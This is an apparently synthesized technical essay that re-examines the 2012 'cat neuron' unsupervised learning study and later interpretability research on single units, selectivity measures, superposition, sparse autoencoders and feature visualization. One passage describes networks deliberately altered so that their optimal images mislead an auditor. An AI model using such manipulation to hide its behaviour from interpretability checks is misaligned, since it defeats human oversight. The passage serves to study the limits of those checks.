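X returned to the story in August 2025 in a series of interviews with its former researchers. The Moonshot Podcast's *Deep Dive* (2025) interview with Dean has a chapter called "The cat video that started it all", soon after one on how the team built a neural network 100 times larger than before. The Ng episode's description refers to the "infamous 'cat video' paper". The network learned from single frames, although the name suggests that it was trained on a video of a cat.

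## What the unsupervised training contributed

The face and cat tests compared a trained network with an untrained one. In 2012, a network could also be taught to recognize objects by training it on labeled photographs from the start. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* includes a comparison with this alternative in its ImageNet experiment, where the unsupervised training made a much smaller difference.

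### The ImageNet control

Le and colleagues started with a network that had already learned from unlabeled images and added a yes-or-no classifier for each category on top. They trained the classifiers on labeled ImageNet photographs and then adjusted all the weights in the network. For the control, they started the same network from random weights and trained it only on the labeled photographs. They trained both networks on a random half of ImageNet and measured accuracy on the other half.

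| ImageNet version | Earlier best | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011: about 14 million images, 22,000 categories | 9.3% | 13.6% | 15.8% |
| 2009: about 9 million images, 10,000 categories | 16.7% | 16.1% | 19.2% |

On 22,000 categories, the pretrained network beat the earlier best by 6.5 points. Without pretraining, the network beat it by 4.3 points, so pretraining added 2.2 points, or about a third of the gain. Most of the "70% relative improvement" in the abstract therefore comes from training a very large network on labels. On 10,000 categories, the network fell 0.6 points short of the earlier best without pretraining, which added 3.1 points and put it ahead.

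The test set is too large for luck in the choice of images to explain these gains. It contains about 7 million photographs, half of the 2011 collection, so a gain of 2.2 points means more than 150,000 additional correct answers. But Le and colleagues report only one result per condition, and training runs that start from different random weights can also produce different results.

In the face test, unsupervised training added 14.7 points to the best unit's accuracy compared with an untrained network. The ImageNet gains are smaller, partly because the control there was a network trained on millions of labels. That network started from random weights and still beat the earlier best result on 22,000 categories, which weakened the main argument for pretraining, that deep networks get stuck without it.

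It is also unclear which images produced the benefit, because the network in this test had learned from both YouTube frames and ImageNet photographs, which people had collected by category. Le and colleagues had objected to the sorted images used to train Stanford's 2009 network, and a milder form of that objection applies to their own pretraining. Pretraining a network on YouTube frames alone would have shown whether unsorted video helps with ImageNet.

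They could also have reported the accuracy after the first step, when only the classifiers had been trained on labels. That figure would have measured how useful the unsupervised features were by themselves. The published figures were measured after fine-tuning, which could have changed any of those features.

### Face features from clustering

Other experiments tested whether the 2012 algorithm was necessary. The clustering system that Coates and colleagues built at Stanford in 2012 was much simpler than the sparse autoencoder. It processed gray patches of 32 × 32 pixels in four steps:

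1. Cut each patch into 16 squares of 8 × 8 pixels and learn 6,400 filters from such squares with a form of K-means. The program assigns each square to the single filter that reconstructs it best, adjusts the filters to fit their squares, and repeats.
2. Sort similar filters into 128 groups. The output of a group is the strongest response among its filters.
3. Collect the 128 outputs from all 16 squares, which gives 2,048 numbers per patch, and learn 150,000 second-layer filters from these numbers with the same form of K-means.
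4. Group the second-layer filters in the same way.

The grouping produces tolerance for small changes. All filters have norm 1, so the distance between filters D and D′ is √(2 − 2D·D′), which is 0 for identical filters and about 1.41 for unrelated ones. In the first layer, a filter joins a group if it lies within 0.3 of any member, which requires D·D′ to be at least 0.955. The group may grow until its two most distant members are 1.5 apart. It can therefore form a chain in which each filter nearly matches the next but the two ends are unrelated, such as an edge that moves across the square in small steps.

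One group from the fourth step, made up entirely of face-selective filters, had an area under the precision-recall curve of 80% on faces. The best single filter reached 86%, but the group still ranked among the ten best features in the network and responded to faces in a wider range of positions and sizes.

When Coates and colleagues ran K-means directly on whole 32 × 32 patches from the full dataset, it learned only edges and arcs, the best of which reached about 45%. The K-means baseline in the 2012 Google–Stanford paper, a single layer with 30,000 clusters, also did poorly on faces. K-means failed in these single-layer setups but succeeded when layers of filtering alternated with layers of pooling. The sparse autoencoder also alternates these layers, which probably mattered more than the exact objective.

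The system ran for three days on 30 machines with a total of 240 processor cores. It used about 17,000 core-hours, roughly one sixty-seventh of what the 2012 network used. This reduction is less impressive than it looks, because the system processed gray 32 × 32 patches, which have 1,024 values each, while the 2012 network processed 200 × 200 color images, which have 120,000. Coates and colleagues concluded that almost any highly scalable version of existing feature-learning ideas would be enough to discover such features. The evidence for "almost any" is thin, because it comes from two systems that share a basic structure and both involved Ng, but it does show that the 2012 objective was not essential.

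### The same network on three machines

The 2013 replication by Coates and colleagues kept the sparse autoencoder but changed the hardware. They used servers with four graphics processors each, linked by a fast network, and trained their smaller model on three servers in only a couple of days. To speed up the calculation, they arranged the units in blocks that shared the same window of the image and moved the window four pixels at a time, but each unit still had its own weights.

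They tested for cats and upper bodies as well as faces, and trained their larger model on 16 servers in about three days. The best units had these accuracies, where guessing gives about 65%:

| Category | 2012 network | 1.8 billion weights | 11.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Bodies | 76.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 74.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The three-machine network did better on faces and bodies and slightly worse on cats, although the first column is only roughly comparable with the others because the test images differed slightly. The result showed that such units did not require 1,000 machines.

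The larger network was worse in all three categories, which surprised its designers. It also had wider filters in its upper layers, so size was not the only difference. Coates and colleagues found that extra nonlinearities and extensive tuning improved its scores slightly, but they had "not yet identified a combination of algorithms and architecture" that gave much better unsupervised results. Le and colleagues had conjectured that earlier work lacked high-level features partly because of a shortage of computing power. The improvement from scaling up to a billion weights fits that conjecture, but the next increase in size brought no further improvement.

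### The supervised turn

Labeled training made a much larger advance in the same year. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network with five convolutional layers and 60 million weights on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 17.0% of the test images according to the paper, or 18.9% according to the abstract on the conference website. Either figure was considerably better than the earlier record. Although Hinton had helped start the work on deep belief nets in 2006, this network had no unsupervised pretraining, and all its weights started from random values.

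The paper also reports a result on the 2009 version of ImageNet, which has about 10,000 categories. A variant with a sixth convolutional layer classified 32.6% of the images correctly on its first guess, compared with 19.2% for the Google–Stanford network with pretraining and 16.1% without it. The two groups split the images differently, but that could hardly explain a gap of 13 points. The networks differed in too many ways to identify a single cause. Still, choices about architecture and supervised training made a much larger difference on this task than the 3.1 points from pretraining.

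The result is also relevant to Hinton's 2006 argument that labels constrain a network's weights too weakly. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries at most about 10 bits, so 1.3 million labels carry at most about 13 million bits, and the network had 60 million weights. Overfitting was a danger, as Hinton's argument implies, but Krizhevsky and colleagues reduced it without unsupervised training. They trained the network on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs and randomly switched off half the units in two upper layers at each training step.

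Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton left unsupervised pretraining out of their 2012 ImageNet network to simplify the experiments, but they expected that it would help, especially if networks grew faster than the supply of labels. Their network nevertheless removed the practical need for pretraining on large labeled datasets. Once deep networks could do without deep belief nets and stacked autoencoders, researchers had less reason to ask what the upper units of those models detected, and they applied activation maximization to networks trained on labels instead.

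### Face units without any training

Baek and colleagues later used the Toronto network, now known as AlexNet, to test how much the architecture can do by itself. They gave it random weights and showed it 200 images each of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, with the categories matched in brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces than to every other category, with p < 0.001 in each comparison.

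In 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth layer were face-selective, or about 0.6%, and almost none were in the first two layers. The units responded less to scrambled faces than to intact ones, so they were not just detecting eyes or patches of skin. They were also selective for faces from image collections that had not been used to identify them. A classifier that used only the 465 face-selective units of one network detected faces nearly as well as one that used the whole layer. Selective units also appeared for 39 of 1,000 ImageNet categories, so the effect was not unique to faces.

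The group also made pictures of what these units respond to most strongly. They showed the network 2,500 random patterns of bright and dark blobs, summed the patterns, weighting each by the unit's response, and repeated the process 100 times, each time starting from the resulting picture. The pictures for face-selective units had a face-like arrangement and correlated more with real faces than the pictures for other units did. A face-like picture therefore does not prove that a unit learned from faces. An optimal image for the best unit in Le and colleagues' network with random weights would have been a useful comparison for the face neuron, but they did not publish one.

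### How both results can hold

These results and the 2012 control appear to conflict mostly because they come from different tests. A significance test measures whether a unit's average response to faces is higher. With 200 images per category, it can detect a small shift, since a difference of about a third of a standard deviation is enough for p < 0.001. The 2012 test measures how many individual images the unit classifies correctly. The best unit with random weights reached only 67.0% on faces in that test, and an even lower 64.8% in the 2013 replication.

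If the responses to faces and to other images follow normal curves of equal width, one can convert the first kind of result into the second for the 2012 mixture of 35% faces:

| Gap between the averages, in standard deviations | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64.8% |
| 0.33 | 65.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.0% |
| 1.7 | 81.7% |

A unit that barely meets Baek and colleagues' criterion for face selectivity would be only 0.2 points more accurate than always answering "no". An untrained network can therefore contain hundreds of face-selective units but no useful face detector. On the same assumption, training raised the gap for the best unit in the 2012 network from about 0.6 to 1.7 standard deviations.

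The choice of image collections may explain part of the remaining difference. A reviewer of another study of face units, *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived*, objected in a published comment that its face and object images came from different datasets and could differ in resolution, pose, background and contrast. The 2012 test has the same problem, so some of the 67.0% may reflect such differences. Baek and colleagues controlled for several of them.

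Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet with labels. In one case they first removed 500 categories' worth of material so that no recognizable faces remained, and the remaining face-selective units were less selective on average than those in the untrained network. In the 2012 network, by contrast, training without detected faces raised the best unit's accuracy from 67.0% to 72.5%. The average over all selective units can fall while the best one improves. Labels for other objects may also make units less selective for faces, which an objective without labels does not encourage. When Baek and colleagues added a face category to the training set, the network had fewer face-selective units than before training, but they were more selective and detected faces better.

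### Doubts about the untrained units

Other researchers have had trouble finding such units under stricter conditions. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* describes a similar search in an untrained ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network. Some units appeared to prefer faces or scenes in the images used to select them, but the preference did not carry over to new test sets. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports selective units in trained networks and none in untrained ones. To count as selective, a unit had to reach t > 7 against every other category and then pass a check on an independent set of images. With 200 images per category, that threshold would require a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, twice what Baek and colleagues required.

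In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) found selective units in an AlexNet with random weights, but substantially fewer than in trained networks. By contrast, Baek and colleagues found more face-selective units before training than after it. Such counts depend heavily on the criterion for selectivity. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, Lado and Dobs (2025) applied four common measures to one trained network. One measure classed up to 20% of the units in a layer as face-selective, and the other three never more than 3%. From the middle layers on, the measures agreed less in an untrained network than in a trained one about which units were the most selective.

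Random weights seem to give some units a weak preference for faces, at least in AlexNet. Whether this preference counts as selectivity depends on the threshold. The evidence for strong preferences that persist on new images comes from trained networks.

### Learning without labels today

Learning from unlabeled images returned under the name self-supervised learning, with different objectives. In contrastive learning, a common form, a program makes two altered versions of each photograph, such as by cropping it in two places and changing the colors. Training moves the network's outputs for the two versions closer together and keeps the outputs for different photographs apart. The network does not have to reconstruct pixels. Meta's DINO models, whose third version appeared in 2025, also learn from altered views of unlabeled images, by training one network to match the output of another.

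Category-selective units appear in such networks too. Prince and colleagues trained AlexNets with two contrastive objectives and found units selective for several kinds of content, including faces and bodies, though one objective produced fewer units for bodies. They conclude that selectivity does not require a training objective that refers to categories. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* reports robust selective units in the final layers of eight self-supervised models. It attributes these units to training and not to the architecture alone, because an untrained ResNet-50 failed the same test.

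These results strongly support the claim that a network can develop a face unit without labels. The first evidence came from one very large network and a test with several weaknesses. Since then, researchers have used better-controlled images and found such units in much smaller networks trained by clustering or contrastive learning. Prince and colleagues also found selective units in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet categories, so labels do not prevent these units from forming.

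Learning without labels can still depend on human choices. Many self-supervised models learn from ImageNet photographs with the labels removed, but people selected those photographs because they showed particular objects. The designers also decide how to alter the images. Training on two crops of each photograph, for example, teaches the network to ignore position and size. The 2012 network had to learn this through its pools of filters. In that respect, the 10 million YouTube frames were a harder test than many that followed.

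The case for the 2012 algorithm is much weaker. It beat ordinary autoencoders with the same computing power, so its pooling and normalization were useful. But clustering also produced face features, a network six times as large produced worse ones, and the gain on ImageNet was two or three points. Current methods still learn from unlabeled images but mostly use different objectives. It is harder to say how much the objective itself matters, because the newer networks also differ in architecture and training images. A fair test would be to train the 2012 network's layers with a contrastive objective on the same YouTube frames and then repeat the search for a face unit.

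## Whether a single unit or its optimal image shows what a network has learned

The claims about face and cat neurons rest on two assumptions that the Montreal and Stanford groups also made: that single units are the right parts of a network to examine, and that a unit's optimal image shows what the unit does. Researchers have tested both assumptions since 2013, but mostly on networks trained on labeled photographs, so the results may not apply to the unsupervised networks of 2009–2012.

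### Random directions in a layer

A layer of n units turns an image x into n activations, which one can treat as a point φ(x) in an n-dimensional space. Examining unit i means looking at one coordinate of that point. One can also choose any other direction v and compute the score

v·φ(x) = Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ(x)

which mixes the activations of all the units. Units in the next layer compute mixtures of this kind anyway, so a network can use a feature stored in a mixture as easily as one that a single unit detects.

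Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether single units are special in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) by comparing them with random directions in the space of a layer's activations. The group included Dumitru Erhan and Ian Goodfellow, who had led the 2009 studies on optimal images and invariance. They used AlexNet, the 2012 network trained on ImageNet labels, and a convolutional network trained on MNIST. For each unit or direction, they collected the held-out images that produced the highest activations. The top images for one unit in the MNIST network shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They found no distinction between units and random directions, and suggested that the information lies in the space as a whole.

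They judged the images by eye and counted nothing. Top images can also look alike when the direction has no special meaning. Suppose a layer of three units maps images of three digits close to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), one point for each digit. The direction (0.5, −0.3, 0.8) gives the digits scores of about 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8, so its top images all show the third digit. Almost any direction would single out one digit, because the layer has already grouped the images.

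### Rotating the units

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgment by eye with a count. They used a collection of images in which people had labeled the pixels for 1,197 concepts, such as colors, textures, parts and objects. For each unit, the program

1. set a threshold that the unit's activation exceeded at 0.5% of all image locations;
2. marked the regions above the threshold;
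3. divided the area shared by these regions and a concept's labeled regions by the total area that either covered;
4. counted the unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the result exceeded 0.04.

A layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected. The threshold for detection was low, since marked and labeled regions of the same size had to share only about 8% of their area.

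The group then rotated the activations in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. They multiplied the 256 activations by a random rotation matrix, so each new coordinate was a mixture of all the units. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could reverse it, but the number of detected concepts fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. If random directions were as interpretable as units, the number should have stayed about the same.

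In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, and the number fell in both. They also retrained the upper layers of one network with and without a rotation underneath. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so recognition did not depend on interpretable units. Their pictures also help explain what Szegedy and colleagues saw. The top images for some mixtures, such as one for heads, looked highly consistent, but these mixtures matched their concepts less well over the whole dataset.

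Single units may be special because the activation function acts on each one separately. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports that rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in an ordinary ResNet-50. In a modified version with no activation function at a layer's output, the number at that output stayed constant under rotation. In another network, ConvNeXt, the number rose.

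All the networks in these rotation tests had learned from labels. The sigmoids in the Montreal networks should also make single units special, and Stanford's sparsity penalty should strengthen the effect because it acts on every hidden unit. In the 2012 Google–Stanford network, pooling squares the outputs of particular filters, which also favors certain axes. A direct test would be to score random mixtures of units on the 2012 face images, using as many mixtures as there are units. If the best mixture came close to the face neuron's 81.7% accuracy, there would be little reason to single out that unit.

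Zhou and colleagues applied their count to 12 networks trained without labels, on tasks such as coloring gray photographs or putting video frames in order, and found many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), however, reports many interpretable units in both supervised and unsupervised models. The 2012 network was trained on a different task from these models, so neither finding shows how many of its units matched an object.

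### How measures of selectivity disagree

Even if single units are special, researchers still have to decide how to measure what they detect. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to more than 5,000 hidden units in AlexNet. To see how the measures differ, take an invented unit and 1,000 test images, of which 100 show cats:

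| Activation | Cat images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 1 | 41 | 90 |
| 0 | 40 | 809 |

The measures give very different results for this unit:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Every cat image activates the unit more than any other image does | No |
| Precision | Share of cats among the top images (here the top 20) | 0.95 |
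| Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) | Difference between the mean activations for cats and for other images, divided by their sum | 0.90 |
| Maximum informedness | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate, at the best threshold | 0.50 |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of cats that activate the unit more than any other image does | 0.05 |

Precision makes the unit look like a cat detector, because 19 of its top 20 images show cats. Recall at perfect precision makes it look almost useless, because only 5 of the 100 cats score higher than the highest-scoring image without a cat. Both measures ignore much of the data. Precision is unaffected by the 40 cats that do not activate the unit, and one mislabeled image can sharply lower the recall score. Informedness uses all the images, and its result here falls between the two.

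Gale and colleagues found the same disagreement in AlexNet. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they tested had a CCMAS above 0.9, meaning their mean activation for the preferred category was at least 19 times their mean for other images. Only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 images. No unit in any of the three layers tested was localist, and the highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08.

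One unit, for example, had a precision of 0.98, because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed monarch butterflies. But 72 of the 1,241 monarchs in the test images did not activate it at all. Its informedness was 0.82, but Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above the threshold that gave this value were not monarchs. They concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

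The 99% figure exaggerates how poorly the unit discriminates, because only about one test image in 580 showed a monarch. A unit that responded to 90% of the monarchs and 8% of the other images would have about the same informedness, and about 98% of the images above its threshold would still show something else. A hidden unit can carry a lot of information about monarchs without being a usable detector by itself.

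Gale and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One definition they consider reasonable requires more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. If the face neuron's activations follow normal curves of equal width, it meets both conditions on the 2012 test images, with about 9,000 hits, 4,100 misses and 2,700 false alarms. It would fail the second condition on random patches of YouTube frames because faces are much rarer there.

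On the same assumption, the maximum informedness is about 0.60 for the face neuron and 0.45 for the cat neuron. Both are below the monarch unit's 0.82, but that unit had an easier test because Gale and colleagues kept only images that AlexNet classified correctly. They also measured only supervised networks. A proper comparison with the 2012 network would require the activations of all its top-layer units on the labeled test images, not just the accuracy of the best unit for each category.

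A unit's selectivity also does not show that the network relies on it. Gale and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Morcos and colleagues in which units with high CCMAS were not especially important for a network's performance. They also describe *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), in which removing the most selective units tended to harm recognition of the corresponding categories more than others. Both studies used supervised classifiers. The equivalent test on the 2012 network would be to train a face classifier on its features, with and without the face neuron. If accuracy hardly changed, other units would have to carry information about faces too.

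### Units that mix several features

The low selectivity may be due to polysemanticity, in which a unit responds to several unrelated things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes such units in the upper hidden layers of a supervised network. For one of them, activation maximization produced a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub, and often produced the same mixture whatever the starting image. So a unit may detect several things even if different random starts produce the same image, which the Montreal group took as a sign that a unit's response has a single peak.

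A network may mix features because it has more of them than units. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes this arrangement, called superposition, as storing more features than there are directions at right angles to one another. Suppose two units have to represent three features, with the following activations:

| Feature in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
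| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Bus | 0 | 1 |
| Guitar | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Unit 1 responds to both cats and guitars. A unit in the next layer can still pick out guitars by computing 0.71 × unit 1 + 0.71 × unit 2, which gives 1 for a guitar and 0.71 for a cat or a bus. With a threshold of 0.8, it responds only to guitars. But if a cat and a bus appear together, the activations are (1, 1) and the sum is 1.41, so the unit responds as if a guitar were present. This method therefore works well only if few features are present at once.

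The example also shows how an optimal image can mislead. If the activations for a cat and a guitar add together, an image that combines them activates unit 1 at 1.71, more than either one alone. Activation maximization may then return a hybrid. If the limit on the image's strength does not allow both, the search may return only a cat, with no sign that the unit also responds to guitars.

Mixed units would not have surprised the researchers who built the early unsupervised networks, since Bengio and colleagues described codes in which each feature helps represent many concepts. But the 2009 and 2012 studies did not look for unrelated features in the same unit. In the Montreal digit networks, one could easily check for them by sorting all the digits that activate a unit, not just the top ones, by label and shape. For the face neuron, one would have to examine the images without faces that activate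 it above its threshold. These might show round objects that resemble faces or things that have nothing in common with faces.

### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

If features lie along mixed directions, researchers need a way to find those directions. The most popular current method uses sparse autoencoders. The 2012 network was itself a sparse autoencoder that learned from images. The newer ones learn from the activations of a network that someone has already trained. For an activation vector a, the autoencoder finds

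a ≈ b + Σₖ zₖdₖ

Here each dₖ is a direction in the layer, b is a constant vector, and only a few of the numbers zₖ are nonzero. Each zₖ is the output of one of the autoencoder's hidden units, which are called latents. The autoencoder usually has many more latents than the original layer has units, so each latent can in principle represent one feature.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such directions reveal about training. It trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. In most of these experiments, 32 latents were active at a time. A second language model wrote an explanation of each sampled latent from the text that activated it, then tried to use the explanation to identify which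 marked words activated the latent.

In many settings, the explanations for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones, though the gap was larger for the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every word, and the explanations then scored close to chance. This suggests that much of the score came from regularities in the text that even an untrained network preserves.

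Training still made a difference that these scores did not capture. In the trained models, latents in deeper layers depended less on any single word or word fragment, while latents in the random models mostly responded to one or a few of these at every depth. Heap and colleagues concluded that a high average score does not prove that a sparse autoencoder has found features the network learned, and they recommended random networks as a routine control. They also cite a study of chess-playing models in which sparse autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, so the result does not hold for every kind of data.

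The 2012 face test was stricter in one respect than tests of automated explanations, because it compared units with labels that people had assigned. An automated explanation only has to predict when a latent is active, which is easy if the latent responds to a single word.

Heap and colleagues studied language models, so their results do not establish what a sparse autoencoder would find in an unsupervised image network. To test this, one could train an autoencoder on the top layer of the 2012 network and another on the same layer with random weights, choose the latent in each that best detects faces, and measure its accuracy on new images. If only the trained network had a latent clearly more accurate than the face neuron, part of what that network had learned about faces would lie in combinations of units.

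### People predict activations from pictures

The Montreal group preferred optimization to finding the real images that most excite a unit, partly because a real image contains many things and does not show which of them excite the unit. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* gives a related reason, that searching only the training or test images is needlessly restrictive. Neither work tests whether people understand a unit better after seeing an optimal image.

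Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used Inception V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels, and measured the average activation of all the units that share a filter. Participants saw reference images that activated these units very strongly or very weakly, then predicted which of two new photographs would strongly activate them. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made by a modern form of activation maximization.

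In the first experiment, the ten participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images, which were either photographs or synthetic images. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. They were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. Without any reference images, their accuracy was close to the chance level of 50%.

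A second experiment, with 23 participants, tested other ways of presenting the images. With only one strongly activating image, which is closest to how the early papers displayed their results, accuracy was 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than others. Picking features that looked easy to interpret hardly changed the results of the first experiment.

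Borowski and colleagues considered the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage in a test on photographs. They replied that explanations mainly have to account for how units behave on natural images. That is a good reply if the goal is prediction, but it does not fully answer the Montreal argument. If the unit whose top images show birds on branches responds to the birds, a participant who thinks it detects branches will still often choose the right photograph, because new photographs of birds tend to contain branches too. The participant can therefore predict the activation correctly without knowing what causes it.

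*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of whether people can tell which part of a photograph activates a unit. Participants saw the same photograph twice, with a square covering a different part each time, and chose the version that would activate the unit more. If the unit responds to birds, and one square hides a bird while the other hides a branch, a participant who thinks the unit responds to branches will choose the wrong version. The study had 174 participants and covered three networks. The visualization method and the network both significantly affected how often participants chose correctly, so how well an optimal image explains a unit depends on both.

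Gale and colleagues tested whether people recognize objects in optimal images. They made 100 images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units, using a separate generator network to keep the images realistic, and asked volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of people answered yes for only 3–4% of the units in two hidden layers, compared with 59% of output units, each of which represents one labeled category. When people agreed on an object in a hidden unit's images, it matched the category of the unit's top image about a quarter to a third of the time.

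These tests all used networks trained for classification, whose synthetic images look very different from the Montreal digits or the 2012 face. One could test the method on the early networks by showing people a digit unit's optimal image, clamped samples, weighted sum or top digits, and asking them which of two new digits excites the unit more.

### Altered networks and a check on unaltered ones

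People may misread a unit's optimal image, but the image may also have little to do with how the unit behaves on photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can happen by altering trained networks. In one version of Inception V1, the optimal images of the output units showed patterns that the researchers had chosen, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made the optimal images of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the accuracy. The alterations worked because the images in the search differ systematically from photographs, for instance by producing much higher activations.

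These experiments matter most to an auditor who receives a network from someone with a reason to hide its behavior. Nobody had such a reason with the networks of 2009–2012, and the experiments are not evidence that ordinary training produces the same deception. However, they prove that a unit's optimal image can be unrelated to its responses to real images, even when the search for that image works correctly.

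Geirhos and colleagues then examined an unaltered Inception V1. For each output unit, they compared its optimal image with photographs from the same category by measuring how similar the activations were in every layer. On their scale, 1 was the similarity between two photographs from the same category, and 0 was the similarity between photographs from different categories. The optimal images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, an optimal image for "cat" was about as similar to cat photographs as a photograph of a pizza was. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

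Some of the difference is expected, because a photograph of a cat also contains a background and lighting that do not matter to the cat unit, and an optimal image can leave them out. Geirhos and colleagues accept differences in simple features such as edges, but they argue that layers that respond to object parts should react to a good optimal image much as they do to a photograph. The result is therefore a serious reason for caution about using optimal images to explain the steps by which a network recognizes something. It is weaker evidence against using them to learn which pattern drives the final unit.

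They advised using optimal images to explore a network, not to confirm a conclusion. In 2012, Le and colleagues instead used one as confirmation, after finding the face neuron with labeled images. Repeating the check on Le and colleagues' network would require comparing the activations for the optimal face with those for real faces in each of the three stages. In the Montreal digit networks, the optimal images contain negative pixels, which no real digit has, so a difference in the first layer would be unsurprising and the upper layers would be more informative.

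### How much a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone can infer about a unit from its extreme images alone. Suppose a unit's output f(x) lies between 0 and 1, and one knows the images that give its highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations. Guessing the midpoint for every other image gives an error of at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2

They proved that for neural networks in general, no rule based only on this information can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer to whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is because for every such function there is another with the same extremes that behaves very differently in between.

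Their result holds even for linear units with more than one input, which seems to contradict the simplest case in the Montreal report, where the optimal image of a first-layer unit is its filter. The difference lies in the limits on the pixels. Take two invented units:

f(x) = 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂

g(x) = 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂

If each pixel must lie between 0 and 1, as Geirhos and colleagues assume, both units have their maximum at (1, 1) and their minimum at (0, 0). Their optimal images are therefore identical, although the image (1, 0) gives 0.75 for f and 0.25 for g. If the norm is fixed at 1 instead, the optimal images are (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), and the ratio of the pixels in each image equals the ratio of the unit's weights. The negative result for linear units therefore does not apply to Montreal's first layer. Fixing the norm does not solve the problem for upper layers, where units with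 the same optimal image can differ in their invariance.

The theorem only rules out a guarantee, and a trained network may behave more regularly than the worst case. Borowski and colleagues asked participants which photograph was closer to a unit's maximum activation, and with the help of synthetic images they chose correctly 82% of the time. Optimal images can therefore be useful in practice, even though nobody can guarantee it in advance. The theorem also covers unsupervised networks, but experiments are needed to show how useful the images are for them.

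### Newer methods and repeated runs

To address strange-looking optimal images, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, instead of maximizing a unit's activation. The references are photographs of the unit's category if it is an output unit, or the image patches that activate it most if it is a hidden unit.

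VITAL produced much clearer pictures than a standard form of activation maximization. Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, a separate network that matches images with descriptions, to test whether pictures made for ResNet-50's output units showed the right category. CLIP identified the intended category in 67% of the VITAL images, 7% of the standard images and 69% of real photographs. ResNet-50 itself assigned only 21% of the standard images to the intended category, even though the search had maximized the activation of that category's unit. The 58 participants in a study also rated the VITAL images higher and described them more accurately.

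VITAL's search relies on photographs, unlike the search that produced the 2012 face picture, so its result partly depends on which photographs the researchers choose. VITAL may show people more clearly what a unit's preferred photographs have in common, but it provides less independent evidence that the unit responds to those features. Görgün and colleagues tested it on networks trained with ImageNet labels. For the face neuron, one could run VITAL with the neuron's top images as references, then with random images, and compare the results.

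Ordinary activation maximization can still reveal something that is hard to see in a unit's top images. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "llama" unit whose optimal images showed diamond-shaped metal fences, which often appear in photographs of llamas. This supports the Montreal group's main reason for using optimization, although the example comes from a supervised network.

The same study ran the optimization six times from the same noise image with the same settings, but the results differed. It uses these differences to explore what a unit has learned instead of reducing them to a single picture. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports similar variation in a model of brain responses. Repeated optimizations for a region that responds to faces consistently produced face-like images, but the image with the highest activation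 was not clearly the most face-like.

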